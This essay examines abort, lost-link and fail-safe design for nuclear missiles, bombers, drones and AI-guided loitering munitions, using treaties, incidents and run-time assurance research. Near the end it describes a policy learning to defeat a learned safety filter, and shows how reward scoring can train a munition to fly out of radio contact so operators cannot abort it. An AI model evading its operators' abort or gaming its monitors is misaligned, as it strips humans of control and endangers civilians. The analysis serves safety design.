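Disarming the warhead would be the cheapest way to stop it, but Frankel thought other methods were needed too, because the country under the missile's path might retaliate unless it believed the danger was over. To show that it was over, he considered a very small nuclear explosion high above the earth. Other countries could detect its X-rays, whereas a government could fake a conventional explosion. A cruise missile could instead disarm, turn towards an ocean and climb to where others could see it.

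#### The stolen code and the unstoppable mistake

Frankel's answer to guessing is convincing, but his answer to espionage is weaker. The disable code helps only after leaders have made a final decision, and it is another secret to protect, because a rogue officer who obtained it could make an unauthorised launch unstoppable. For that reason, Frankel wanted senior commanders to keep the code. He also quoted McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, who said a president "would want to be told that there is no risk", which no system of codes can guarantee.

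An abort could also change how leaders behave. Frankel thought that after leaders launched their missiles in response to a warning of attack, it might give them about 20 more minutes to find out whether the warning was real. He acknowledged the objection that a president might then use launches to "play chicken". He found that retired submarine commanders mostly disliked the idea because it made their weapons more complicated and less reliable.

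Others preferred to prevent the launch. In a letter to Congress, Garwin (1991) and the physicist Hans Bethe opposed a missile defence against accidental Soviet launches and recommended helping the Soviet Union to improve its launch controls. These would include *permissive action links*, which require someone to enter a code before a warhead arms, as War on the Rocks explains. Such a link authenticates the order to arm and fails safely, because the warhead can't go off if the code never arrives, whereas a warhead that should be destroyed in flight continues to its target if the destruct code doesn't reach it.

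Proposals for a missile abort have come up several times. Cole (2001) reported that the former senator Sam Nunn had proposed fitting missiles with self-destruct devices, which Nunn considered cheaper and more effective than missile defence. Allen, a retired general, and Levin, who runs a technology company, want a one-way abort link in Sentinel, the planned replacement for Minuteman III, and argue that modern cryptography can protect it.

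That addresses the fear of a forged signal better than it addresses General Power's objection, which was about insiders. A stronger cipher doesn't stop someone who already has the key. Allen and Levin also assume that nobody has tampered with the missile's electronics. But without an abort, nobody can correct a mistake during the half hour that a land-based missile takes to reach Russia. How the two risks compare depends on how often each would occur, and neither critics nor supporters of an abort have good data on that.

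### What conventional weapons can borrow

The strongest argument against an abort for nuclear missiles is that an enemy who could use it to destroy them in flight would leave the country unable to retaliate. This argument is weaker for most conventional weapons, because an enemy who stops one Mini Harpy saves only one radar. It is stronger when hundreds of munitions share a key, which is a reason to adopt Frankel's separate codes and storage, and to split any code that could stop them all.

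The launching crew is the obvious first holder of an autonomous weapon's abort key, preferably with a second holder elsewhere in case the crew loses its link or misjudges the situation. The launch of such a weapon is usually legitimate, and the danger is that the target changes or the learned policy makes a mistake. Frankel chose different holders because he was guarding against unauthorised launches. He gave the decision to abort to the same national leaders who could order an attack, and he wanted to keep the launch and destruct functions apart at lower levels.

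A disable code is a poor fit for these weapons because it would remove the crew's last control over a learned policy just as the attack begins. If the crew suspects that an enemy has stolen a key, they could keep the abort available by sending an authenticated order to switch to a spare key.

The one-way link that Allen and Levin propose suits munitions that must stay hidden, because they can receive an abort without transmitting. But the crew would not receive the short status message that could otherwise confirm the abort.

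Frankel's demand for prompt notification also applies to conventional missiles that might cross a border. In March 2022 an Indian missile turned into Pakistan, flew on for several minutes and crashed near the town of Mian Channu. Inkstick's *Can You Hack a Nuke* recounts that the missile carried no nuclear warhead, but that Pakistan didn't know this and scrambled its jets while India said nothing. Even a successful abort could have looked like an attack to Pakistan, so the abort procedure should include a call to the neighbouring country.

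## Decide what the weapon does when no message arrives

Authentication stops a weapon from accepting forged orders, but it doesn't help when no order arrives. Silence may mean that the crew is satisfied with the attack, or that an enemy is jamming the link, a hill is blocking the signal, the receiver has broken or the operator is dead. The weapon can't distinguish these cases. If its designers haven't chosen what it does next, the software will carry on with its last instruction or fall back on a default that nobody thought about.

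Different users have settled on very different rules:

| Vehicle | What it does in silence | What a broken radio costs |
|---|---|---|
| US nuclear bomber, late 1950s | Turns back at a set point | That bomber's part in the attack |
| Vehicle on a test range | Stays or comes down inside the evacuated area | Possibly the vehicle |
| Unarmed drone | Flies home or to a holding point | The rest of the flight |
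| Many battlefield weapons | Continue the attack | The chance to call the attack off |

If a battlefield weapon continues its attack after its radio fails, people near the target may suffer the loss, rather than the owner, as with the bomber, the range vehicle and the unarmed drone.

### Bombers that needed an order to go on

The US Air Force applied positive control to its nuclear bombers, which meant that they turned back if no message arrived. *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS*, a top-secret 1958 paper that the State Department's Office of the Historian later published, explains why. Early warning of a Soviet attack was poor, decisions were slow, and there was no authority to launch the bombers on alert. Launching at the first warning would save the bombers from destruction on the ground, but the warning might be false.

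Under the procedure, which the Air Force called "Fail Safe", crews would take off and fly towards their targets. At a given point on the route they would turn round and go home unless they had received the "go" word. On 1 March 1958 the chief of staff instructed Strategic Air Command to launch its alert force this way automatically in a defence emergency. Time's *The Safety Catch On the Deterrent* adds that the turning point varied with every mission, and that a crew that received the order to proceed still had to check it with base.

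In tests, the "go" word reached 95 per cent of the aircraft. Under Fail Safe, the other 5 per cent would have gone home even in a real attack. If crews had instead been free to continue unless they heard a recall, and the same radios had delivered the recall equally often, 5 per cent of the bombers would have flown on to their targets with nuclear weapons after a false alarm.

The Air Force also used positive control for bombers that stayed in the air for long periods. From September to December 1958, in a trial called Head Start, it kept nuclear-armed B-52s from Loring Air Force Base in Maine continuously airborne. According to the National Security Archive, the crews received frequent radio messages that needed no answer, while a different message would have committed them to combat. Without that message they stayed in their orbits. A crew that stopped hearing the routine messages could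 suspect a fault in its own radio.

The rule suited bombers because they had crews to follow it and could carry enough fuel to get home. But anyone who blocked the "go" word could have sent the force home. The chief of staff's promise of a launch "without the slightest risk" holds only for the risk of a mistaken attack. B-52s on airborne alert later crashed with hydrogen bombs on board, in Spain in 1966 and in Greenland in 1968.

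### How a vehicle detects that its link has gone

A bomber crew could apply Fail Safe with a map and a radio, but an unmanned vehicle needs equipment to determine when it has gone too long without a message. A common method is a *heartbeat*, a short message that the ground station sends at regular intervals. Each heartbeat resets a timer on the vehicle, and if the timer runs out, the vehicle treats the link as lost.

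The timer should be long enough to tolerate lost heartbeats but short enough to run out before an attack ends. Suppose the ground station sends one heartbeat per second and noise destroys 26 per cent of them, the same share as for the 300-bit order in the earlier example. Five in a row will be lost about three times an hour, so a five-second timer would keep interrupting weapons that were working normally. Ten in a row will be lost only about once in 270 hours. But a Switchblade at top speed covers about 500 metres in ten seconds, so an attack that begins closer to the target than that would be over before a ten-second timer ran out. Like orders, heartbeats also need authentication and a number that increases with each message. Otherwise an enemy could replay old heartbeats to keep the timer from running out.

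When no message arrives on a test range, the vehicle may fall or keep flying, as long as it stays inside the evacuated area. The range standard, RCC 319-25, mentions two kinds of fail-safe for a termination system, one that acts when power is lost and one that acts when the heartbeat signal stops. A project needs specific approval to use the vehicle's ordinary equipment for either.

For crewed aircraft converted into targets, a note in the standard permits a fail-safe that acts only when both the ordinary control link and the separate termination link have failed. This makes sense because the range can still send a terminate command over whichever link works. It also saves aircraft. If each link drops out on one flight in 50 and the dropouts are independent, a fail-safe that responds to either dropout would end about one flight in 25, while one that waits for both would end one in 2,500.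 The second figure doesn't account for jamming, which can hit both links together.

The same note warns about faults that would prevent the equipment from recognising that a link has gone. Elsewhere, the standard gives an example in its list of hardware faults that software must cope with. A buffer, or short-term store for incoming data, does not refresh, so the processor reads the same data repeatedly. If the data are a heartbeat from two minutes ago, the link appears healthy. Checking that each heartbeat has a new number would catch this.

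Waiting until both links are lost makes hidden faults more dangerous. Suppose one receiver in 1,000 keeps reporting a good signal after losing it. If the fail-safe responds to the loss of either link, both receivers must have the fault to disable it, which happens in one vehicle in a million. If it waits for both losses, a fault in either receiver disables it, which happens in about two vehicles in 1,000. Switching off the transmitter once before take-off isn't enough to find every such fault. RCC 319-25 therefore requires fail-safe circuits that accept injected failures, and testers must inject them during design qualification, unit acceptance and the end-to-end test.

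### A late command and a stray one

When an unarmed drone loses its link and flies home, the crew can regain contact at the base over a direct radio link, as Fern et al. explain in a NASA paper on contingency procedures. These procedures differed greatly between aircraft and missions, and U.S. operators agreed on them with the FAA case by case. Some procedures send the aircraft to a waiting area first. A U.S. Air Force procedure for the RQ-7B Shadow, a small reconnaissance drone, has the aircraft circle at a "Lost-Link Holding and Ditch Point" until communications return. If communications fail before take-off, the Shadow stays on the runway.

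The Navy blamed a software anomaly when the Fire Scout helicopter failed to fly home and strayed towards Washington in August 2010. According to The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010), which draws on reporting by Aviation Week, a command "apparently" reached the helicopter just as it was about to start its return routine, and made it abandon the routine and fly on. Its transponder was broadcasting the code for lost communications to air traffic control, so the onboard equipment had detected the lost link correctly. The helicopter then failed to carry out the planned response.

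The operators had no contact with the helicopter for about 20 minutes. Admiral Sandy Winnefeld, who headed the US air defence command, told reporters that commanders could either let it run out of fuel and hope it came down in a farmer's field, or shoot it down, possibly over houses. They were about to send up F-16s when the operators regained control, according to AFP's *US weighed shooting down runaway robotic helicopter* (2010), although Winnefeld said they were "not close" to firing. FlightGlobal reported at the time that the Navy then restricted Fire Scout flights and wrote a software modification.

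If The Register's account is right, a designer could prevent a repeat by keeping the aircraft in the lost-link state until the crew sends a specific order to resume control, so that a leftover steering command has no effect. Testers would also have to send ordinary commands at many moments just before and after the timer runs out, because a coincidence of a fraction of a second may never have occurred in the more than 1,000 hours the fleet had flown by the time of the incident.

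#### Drone boats that started or stopped

In 2025 the US Navy had trouble with unintended messages as well as missing ones. On 23 June a support boat was towing an unmanned vessel out of Channel Islands Harbor in California when the vessel's engine started. The vessel accelerated past the support boat and capsized it. Rescuers recovered the boat's captain, who declined medical attention. A Navy spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the vessel had received an "inadvertent command", but did not answer when asked whether a person or a technical fault had caused it (*Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*).

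A month later, another drone boat stalled during a test off California. While officials tried to fix a software glitch, a second boat hit it from the side, vaulted over its deck and crashed back into the water. Reuters obtained videos of the collision. The only account of the cause comes from an anonymous person with direct knowledge, who attributed both accidents to software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and the external autonomy software. The Navy and the two manufacturers declined to comment.

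The towing accident shows the need for a physical switch that isolates the engine, because a software rule such as "ignore commands while under tow" would depend on the same software whose communication had broken down. The collision shows that the rule for what grouped boats do when no message arrives must also cover the boats that are still moving. They should steer round an idle neighbour without waiting for an order.

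In August, an outage of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite network, stopped a whole group of two dozen unmanned vessels at once and left them drifting off the coast for almost an hour, according to Reuters' *Starlink Outage Exposes Pentagon’s Growing Reliance on SpaceX* (2026). A boat drifting at one knot would move nearly two kilometres in that time. No enemy was involved. The Navy's own use can also overload a link. A safety report on tests in April 2025 found that Starlink struggled when crews used it to control several vehicles together.

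### Jamming in Ukraine

In the war in Ukraine, drone crews have to expect to lose contact near the target. Each side makes several million drones a year and jams the other's along the front, and many drones have fallen out of the sky before reaching a target. Armies expect the link to fail, so they buy drones that can continue without it. *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025) describes one method, in which the pilot picks a target in the camera picture and the drone locks on to its image. The drone can then keep flying towards the target after the pilot loses contact.

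Ukraine introduced AI targeting on a large scale in short-range attack drones in 2025 and in longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026, according to Trench Art, a newsletter on military affairs. One of the fixed-wing drones is the Hornet, a loitering munition with a range of more than 200 km. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports that Ukraine used that many Hornets in three months and that most of the strikes relied on AI guidance and targeting, but the figures come from one unnamed defence source. A Russian security source in the same article said that most Ukrainian drones flew preset routes, but that those sent against high-value targets were still under active control.

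#### The case for continuing

If a drone aborts whenever it loses its signal, the enemy can protect a tank with a jammer alone, without having to forge an abort command. The pilot has also already chosen the target, so in its last stretch the drone is carrying out a human decision, much as an artillery shell does after it is fired. Armies have long accepted that they cannot recall a shell.

Stopping can also be dangerous, because a drone that drops near the front may land with a live warhead in a place nobody chose. For pilots, the alternative to an AI-guided hit is often no hit. A Ukrainian drone pilot with the call sign Mex told Pavlov and Hunder that without the guidance system his unit "simply could not" have hit what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 km away.

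#### The case for stopping

The comparison with a shell works only if the weapon still goes where the pilot aimed it. Mex also said that when he sets the aiming point from two or three kilometres out, the software moves it onto the vehicle, using a memory built up in training from motorcycles, cars and other objects. The final aim therefore comes partly from a learned model. At 100 km/h, the weapon takes about 70 to 110 seconds to fly that distance, long enough for a bus to stop beside the target or for soldiers to surrender.

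The model may also lose the target. A Ukrainian drone operator named Bohdan, whose unit tested such systems, told Euromaidan Press that they were "raw, unfinished tech" and performed badly when a vehicle drove over uneven ground. The software may have improved since, but a system that loses a moving vehicle could lock on to a different one, and nobody can correct it if the link has gone.

A strike on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 shows what can happen when a drone has no link to an operator from the start. Three civilians died near a petrol station. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that Ukrainian specialists found no antenna for an operator on the drone, only a camera and a small Nvidia computer. They believe an operator programmed it to fly to the petrol station and choose its own final target there, such as a propane tank. According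 to The Insider, the drone instead failed to steer round a nearby building and exploded there.

Most of this evidence comes from Ukrainian officials, who are a party to the war. The reporters photographed the computers from two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed the hardware model from the pictures. The strike also supports an abort requirement only indirectly. The operators had sent the drone to a petrol station in a city, and there is no sign that they would have called it off. But the drone had no receiver on board, so they couldn't have done so.

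#### A rule for the last stretch

Fibre-optic cables are an alternative to autonomy for dealing with jamming. Russia attached them to its drones, and jammers can't block them. Vitaliy Goncharuk, a technology executive who once chaired Ukraine's AI committee, told Euromaidan Press that this worked far better than AI-based targeting. A cable adds weight, limits range and can snap, but it lets the pilot abort up to the last moment. An army that says it has to do without an abort should explain why it can't use a cable.

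Whether a drone that must rely on radio should stop or continue after losing its link depends largely on how often crews with a working link call off an attack in its last minute or two. Suppose 1,000 drones lose their links after a pilot has approved the target, and crews would have waved off 20 of them. If all the drones continue, they carry out 20 attacks that crews would have stopped, whereas if they all stop, the army gives up 980 attacks it still wanted. In a town full of civilians, crews might have waved off 200, which would make stopping look much better. These figures are invented, but armies could measure the real ones on flights whose links hold.

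A sensible rule would therefore depend on the place and on what the crew has already approved. If the link fails before anyone has approved a target, the munition should hold and then go to its planned end state. It should not pick a target while the link is down, a restriction the 2012 version of Directive 3000.09 placed on semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms. If the link fails after approval, the munition might continue against that object alone for up to 30 seconds, then disarm and divert if the tracker loses the object or time runs out. For attacks in a town, the crew could set that limit to zero before launch.

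Under such a rule, a jammer placed close to the target no longer protects it, and the weapon can't act on an approval based on what the pilot saw more than half a minute earlier. The weapon would still not count as operator-supervised on a strict reading of the directive.

### Limits that need no message

An approval that expires is one of several limits that work without radio contact. The directive calls for limits on both time and area, which have different weaknesses.

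A **clock** is the most robust. It needs only an oscillator and a battery, and an enemy can't jam it. The main danger is that other software resets it, so it should run on separate hardware that starts at release and that the flight computer can't restart. A clock also limits how far the weapon can fly while armed, even if the weapon doesn't know its position. The drone in the earlier example was due to hit its target after 60 minutes. If it misses and its clock disarms the warhead at minute 65, it can carry a live warhead at most 15 km further at 180 km/h in still air, or 17.5 km with a 30 km/h tailwind. The crew can check on a map whether there is a town within that distance of the target.

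A **boundary** is more precise than a clock, but it works only if the weapon can determine its position accurately. An enemy who jams the control link could also interfere with satellite navigation, and a false signal could make the weapon register as inside its area after it has left. An inertial unit can't be jammed, but its error grows with time. If the position could be wrong by two kilometres, the weapon has to turn back two kilometres before the real boundary. Once the possible error is as large as the remaining margin, the weapon may already have reached the boundary and should break off. If the weapon uses a learned model to match camera images to a map, the boundary, unlike the clock, also depends on that model.

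**Fuel** limits the length of every flight, but the limit is seldom useful. The runaway Hellcat of 1956 flew until its tank was empty, and Winnefeld's commanders considered waiting for the same thing to happen in 2010. A crew can shorten a fuelled drone's maximum flight by loading less fuel, but this leaves a smaller reserve for holding or coming home. Most electric munitions launch with a full battery whatever the distance to the target. A weapon that runs out of fuel or charge comes down wherever it is, and its warhead may still work.

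The clock, the boundary and the fuel supply only determine when the weapon must stop being dangerous. A mechanism on board then has to disarm it, crash it or blow it up, and that mechanism can fail too. The law on torpedoes and mines addresses this problem.

### The rules for torpedoes and mines

Since at least 1907, states have regulated weapons that nobody can call back. The Eighth Hague Convention of that year forbids the use of torpedoes that do not become harmless after missing their target. A torpedo can comply by sinking at the end of its run. The convention also sets what is in effect a lost-link rule for unanchored contact mines, banning them unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control.

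Neither rule sets a maximum failure rate, so a navy could claim to comply with a mechanism that often jams. The torpedo rule also depends on it being clear when the weapon has missed. A loitering munition that flies past its target can turn round and try again, so a requirement modelled on the rule would have to define when the munition has missed for good. It could set a maximum number of passes or a time limit.

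Amended Protocol II, the mine treaty of 1996, is much more exact about anti-personnel mines that artillery or aircraft scatter. No more than 10 per cent of the activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup that deactivates it. With both, no more than one activated mine in 1,000 may still function as a mine after 120 days.

The treaty gives no separate figure for the backup, but the other two figures imply one. Suppose an army scatters 1,000 mines and the self-destruct mechanism only just meets the standard, destroying 900. At most one of the remaining 100 may still work on day 120, so the backup may fail in at most 1 per cent of them. In general, if the self-destruct fails with probability *p* and the backup fails independently with probability *q*, then *p* × *q* must not exceed 0.001. If the self-destruct failed in only 2 per cent of mines,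 the backup could fail in 5 per cent. The calculation assumes that no mine destroys itself between day 30 and day 120. If some did, the backup could fail slightly more often.

It matters more that the two mechanisms fail independently than that they meet either figure. If a manufacturing defect disables both mechanisms in one mine out of 200, five mines in 1,000 stay live, which is five times the limit, however well the mechanisms work in the other mines. Self-deactivation, the backup that the treaty prescribes, helps to avoid such shared failures because a flat battery, which may stop the self-destruct charge from going off, also makes the mine inoperable.

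A loitering munition can use the same arrangement with minutes instead of days. A requirement might allow no more than 5 munitions in 100 to fail to disarm within ten seconds of reaching their time limit, and no more than one in 1,000 to be capable of exploding an hour later. The backup could then fail in at most 2 per cent of the munitions that had not disarmed. To make the backup as independent as the mine's battery, the designer could power the fuze only from a small cell that runs down within the hour and add a resistor that drains the firing capacitor. Neither part needs software or a radio. States are now discussing a self-destruct clause for autonomous weapons, and the mine treaty contains wording with numerical limits that they could use. A deactivated weapon still contains its explosive, though. Of the 100 mines that failed to destroy themselves, 99 may be inoperable, but somebody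 still has to clear them.

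## Keep the learned policy from blocking an abort

A timer that disarms a warhead works the same way whether written rules or a trained network steers the weapon. But a weapon ordered to break off, hold or return has to keep flying to carry out the order, and the learned policy may control that flight.

### What changes when the controller is learned

Engineers who build a conventional autopilot specify what it should do in each mode and test it against that specification. A learned policy has no such specification, and its behaviour depends on the situations it met in training. If a munition was trained only against radars on open hills and receives an abort order while diving at a radar on a rooftop, it will still act, but its response will not have been specified.

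A neural network produces an output for any input, whereas a conventional program often reports an error when its input makes no sense. The network's output for an unfamiliar picture can look as reliable as its output for a familiar one, so the operator may get no warning before the policy fails.

Learned controllers can behave unexpectedly in flight even after careful simulation. In December 2022, they first flew the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force has modified for testing. DARPA (2023), the Pentagon research agency that ran the programme, reported no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results". A safety pilot was on board to take over, but a munition cannot carry one.

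The learned policy can also change quickly. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, engineers switched the X-62A's algorithms in minutes, and pilots sometimes flew tests for two programmes within hours of each other. Retraining alters many of a network's weights at once, so an update that improves its recognition of radars may also change how it responds to an abort command. Any abort that depends on the policy needs retesting after each update.

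### Three ways to connect the abort

A designer can feed the abort order into the network as an input, alongside the camera picture, speed and height, and train the network to respond to it. When this works, it gives the smoothest abort, because the network can choose a pull-out that suits the terrain. But the order has an effect only if the network's learned weights give it enough influence in that situation. There is no written rule to inspect, so the only evidence that the abort works is a list of situations in which it has worked.

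With a bypass, the abort order goes from the receiver straight to a motor cut-off or the arming device, as the Range Commanders Council prescribes for flight termination. The policy may keep calculating steering commands, but the motor has stopped or the warhead is safe. A bypass can't bring the weapon back, because it can only switch components off.

The policy can weaken even a perfect bypass, because it determines where the munition is when the order arrives. A flight path behind a ridge blocks the signal, a steep bank can turn the antenna away from the transmitter, and a very fast final dive leaves no time to abort. A requirement for a bypass should also limit how long the munition may fly out of contact.

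In a takeover design, a switch between the policy and the control surfaces normally passes on the policy's commands. When an abort order arrives, or a monitor detects that the munition is close to a limit, the switch connects a conventional autopilot instead. The autopilot doesn't have to match the policy's abilities, which *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats as fundamental to this kind of design. It must climb, circle and fly to a set point, but it never has to find a radar. The switch should be separate from the computer that runs the policy, or a frozen computer will block the takeover.

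| Design | For termination | For recall |
|---|---|---|
| Abort as an input | Unsuitable, because a faulty policy can block it | Weak, because it works only where training has covered the situation |
| Bypass to hardware | Suitable | Cannot fly the weapon home, but can disarm it |
| Takeover by a backup | Adds parts that can fail, though its monitor can trigger the bypass | Suitable if the backup has its own computer and sensors |

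A munition can carry both a takeover and a bypass. On the Mini Harpy, a wave-off could hand control to the backup autopilot. If the munition didn't begin to climb within a second, the operator could disarm the warhead through the bypass.

### Run-time assurance step by step

Engineers call the takeover design *run-time assurance* when a monitor works continuously during the flight. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a filter between an unverified controller and the vehicle. The filter changes a command only when safety requires it. Suppose a munition is flying at 50 metres per second (180 km/h) straight towards the edge of its permitted area.

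1. **Monitor.** Several times a second, the monitor reads the munition's position, height, speed and heading, along with the command that the policy is about to send.
2. **Switching rule.** The monitor then calculates where the munition would be after that command, and whether the backup could still keep it inside the area from there. If so, the command goes through.
3. **Backup controller.** If not, the backup takes over. It flies a level turn away from the edge and then circles, which an aircraft can do safely for as long as it has fuel.
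4. **Handing back.** The backup keeps control until a condition for release is met.

The switching rule has to be predictive, because a munition that is still inside its area may already be certain to leave it. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't hit anything yet but can't brake in time. Engineers can work out beforehand every state from which the backup can still recover, or the monitor can simulate the backup's flight on board each time it checks. Simulation works better for complex vehicles, but it becomes less accurate the further ahead it predicts.

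When the backup should return control to the policy depends on why it took over. After a near miss with a boundary, the policy can resume once the munition is safely inside. After an abort order, the backup must keep control until an authenticated order to resume arrives, because otherwise the policy could return to the attack as soon as the munition was flying level.

#### The margin

The radius of a level turn is *V*² / (*g* × tan *φ*), where *V* is the speed, *g* is the acceleration of gravity and *φ* is the bank angle. At 50 metres per second and a bank of 45 degrees, the radius is 255 metres. If a munition is flying straight at the boundary when it starts to turn, it travels one radius further in that direction before it is parallel to the boundary.

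Suppose the monitor, the switch and the roll into the bank delay the turn by 1.5 seconds, which adds 75 metres. The turn takes another eight seconds, and a tailwind of 10 metres per second carries the munition a further 95 metres over the full 9.5 seconds. If the measured position could be wrong by 50 metres, the total margin is 475 metres.

With a margin of 300 metres, the munition could cross the line by up to 175 metres even if the monitor detected every approach correctly. A margin of 475 metres would prevent this, but in a search area two kilometres wide, that margin on each side takes up almost half the width. A monitor that simulates the turn on board wastes less space, because a munition flying parallel to the edge can safely come much closer than one heading straight for it.

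#### What the method proves

The safety argument rests on the monitor, the switch and the backup, whatever commands the policy sends. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers therefore don't have to verify the monitor again whenever they change the main controller, which is a great advantage if they retrain the policy every few weeks. They can skip this step only while the rest of the vehicle stays the same, because a heavier warhead or a new wing changes how the munition turns. Hobbs and colleagues also warn that the method supplements confidence in the main controller and doesn't replace it. A munition whose policy kept running into its limits would be safe but useless.

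### From Simplex to the F-16

Run-time assurance grew out of the *Simplex architecture*, which pairs a high-performance controller with a simple, trusted one. *GURU* (2026) credits the architecture to a 2001 paper by Sha. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), it was originally meant to let engineers test new controllers on safety-critical systems and update control software while a system was running. Engineers face much the same problem when they test and update a policy that is retrained often.

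The standards body ASTM has since published F3269, a standard for run-time assurance on unmanned aircraft. It allows several backups, such as one for avoiding the ground and another for staying out of forbidden airspace. The design needs an order of priority for when the aircraft nears two limits at once. For example, a munition that receives an abort in a dive should pull up before turning for its holding point. Standards for the learned component are less advanced. *GURU* lists a joint process standard from the aerospace bodies SAE and EUROCAE as still in development, so a contract can cite a published standard for the monitor more easily than for the network.

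The best-known system of this kind supervises human pilots. The US Air Force began fitting its F-16s with an automatic ground collision avoidance system in the autumn of 2014. In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. Hobbs and colleagues report that the jet fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. The system's backup controller has a single manoeuvre, which is to roll the wings level and pull up, and it saved the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

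The designers ranked their requirements in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. One pilot had explained that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots switch the system off. To find out when an intervention counts as a nuisance, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive at the ground and recover when they no longer felt comfortable. These flights led to the criterion that the system should wait until less than 1.5 seconds remain to begin a recovery.

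An army could face the same pressure if a monitor broke off too many good attacks. But the ranking suits a human pilot, who is usually right about the ground, and copying it for a learned policy with no such record would be a mistake. Range operators put the limit first because they would rather lose a vehicle than endanger a town. A weapon's requirements should state which order applies, and the policy must not be able to switch off the monitor.

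### Learned controllers on the X-62A

According to DARPA, after the first flights in 2022, learned controllers flew the X-62A in mock dogfights against a crewed F-16 in 2023, and demonstrations continued in 2024. Automatic limits called safety trips guarded the aircraft. Safety pilot Bill Gray told the aviation publication The Air Current that they "protect the airplane very, very well". Although "completely unproven robots" were flying, the testers rated every flight low risk, meaning no riskier than an ordinary F-16 flight.

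*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent trial of such limits, using a filter flown on the X-62A in September 2024. Over five flights and 14 test points, a pilot tried to break limits on height, position and g-force, alone and in combination. In one test the filter held the jet between 18,700 and 22,700 feet while the pilot tried to climb through the ceiling and then dive through the floor. In another, the pilot repeatedly banked towards a forbidden area during a ten-minute run, and the jet never entered it.

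Singletary and colleagues count all 14 points as successes, despite small violations. The g-force exceeded its limit by fractions of a g because the filter capped the command, and the aircraft didn't follow the command as neatly as the filter's simple model did. That model treats the jet as a single point and leaves out wind. The jet also bobbed gently near the height limits as control shifted between the pilot and the filter.

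The filter doesn't switch abruptly. It mixes the two commands according to

command = (1 − *λ*) × pilot's command + *λ* × backup's command, with *λ* = *e*^(−*βh*).

Here *h* measures the remaining safety margin and *β* sets how sharply the filter responds. *λ* rises from near 0 far from any limit, where the pilot flies, to 1 at the limit, where the backup flies. Throughout the height test *λ* stayed below 1, so the pilot kept some control. Sharing control this way works well for keeping an aircraft inside an area, but it is the wrong way to carry out an abort, because the policy the crew wants to stop would still be partly steering. An abort order should set *λ* to 1 and keep it there.

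The pilot in these tests was human. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) tested a similar filter in simulation, with a neural network flying an X-62A. After tuning, the filter prevented collisions and boundary violations. A deliberately hostile human is a demanding test for a filter whose proof doesn't depend on who is flying, but a network could send commands that no pilot would, such as reversals many times a second, so the filter still needs flight tests with a network in control.

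The same approach can work on small aircraft. Singletary and colleagues earlier tested it on a quadrotor, a small drone with four propellers, which stopped from more than 100 km/h without crossing a virtual boundary.

Learned controllers now use real sensor data. DefenseScoop reports that the X-62A flew 27 autonomous intercepts over eight flights, using live infrared data to find its target. A policy is most likely to meet input unlike its training data when it relies on live sensors, and the number of intercepts does not measure how reliably the aircraft would have broken one off.

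### A monitor can't recognise a school bus

Ordinary instruments can measure speed, height and distance from a boundary, and engineers can state exactly which values are safe. But to enforce a limit such as "the target is not a bus", the monitor would have to recognise buses in a camera picture, a task that engineers gave to a learned model because they couldn't write rules for it. The bus on the hilltop would therefore trip none of the monitor's limits.

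Adding a second recognition network helps less than it would if the two networks failed independently. If each network misses one bus in 100 and the misses are independent, both miss one in 10,000. But networks trained on similar pictures tend to miss the same buses, perhaps those in deep shadow or under snow. If the second network misses half the buses that the first one misses, both miss one in 200. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), which extends the Simplex idea to perception, notes that simple duplication remains vulnerable to such shared faults, and favours different algorithms or different sensors. A heat sensor, for example, might detect a row of warm bodies in a bus that both camera networks miss.

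A policy can also learn to get around a learned monitor. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) mentions an earlier experiment in which the policy being trained learned to produce inputs that defeated a learned filter meant to block bad actions.

A second network can still be worth having if it may only stop an attack and never approve one, because it can then save lives and its mistakes lead only to lost missions. If it wrongly reports a bus in one attack out of 50, the army loses 2 per cent of its attacks. Simple checks can catch some related errors, such as breaking off if the aim point moves more than 30 metres from the spot that the operator approved. But a bus beside the right radar still depends on a person who sees the picture in time and has an abort that works.

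### How training can teach a policy to avoid an abort

Training can produce a policy that makes an abort less likely to arrive, as well as one that responds badly when it does.

Suppose a policy learns in a simulator where a completed strike scores 1 and an aborted one scores 0. On the direct route to the target, the simulated operator aborts 30 per cent of attacks. A detour behind a ridge takes the munition out of radio contact, so no abort can reach it, but the extra time and battery use lower the score by 0.1. The direct route scores 0.7 on average and the detour scores 0.9. Training makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely, so it favours the detour.

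The policy can learn to evade its operator without being programmed to do so and without any concept of an operator. Training only has to include both routes often enough for the difference in score to show. In this example the detour lowers the score by 10 per cent, so it scores higher on average whenever more than 10 per cent of runs on the direct route are aborted. A safer operator, who aborts more often, therefore increases the detour's advantage.

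Changing the score for an abort can lead the policy to avoid aborts or to seek them. A penalty of 1 for each aborted attack lowers the direct route's score to 0.4 and increases the detour's advantage. If an aborted attack earns the same 1 as a strike, the direct route scores 1 and the detour no longer has an advantage. But if only 80 per cent of attacks that go ahead hit their target, an abort scores 1 while an attack averages 0.8, so the policy gains by attracting aborts, for instance by approaching along a busy road.

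The design that feeds the abort into the network has this problem because engineers must include aborts in training to teach the policy to respond to them. Bypass and takeover don't require aborts in training. Aborts can also enter the training data later, if engineers retrain a policy on recordings of real missions and score the aborted ones as failures.

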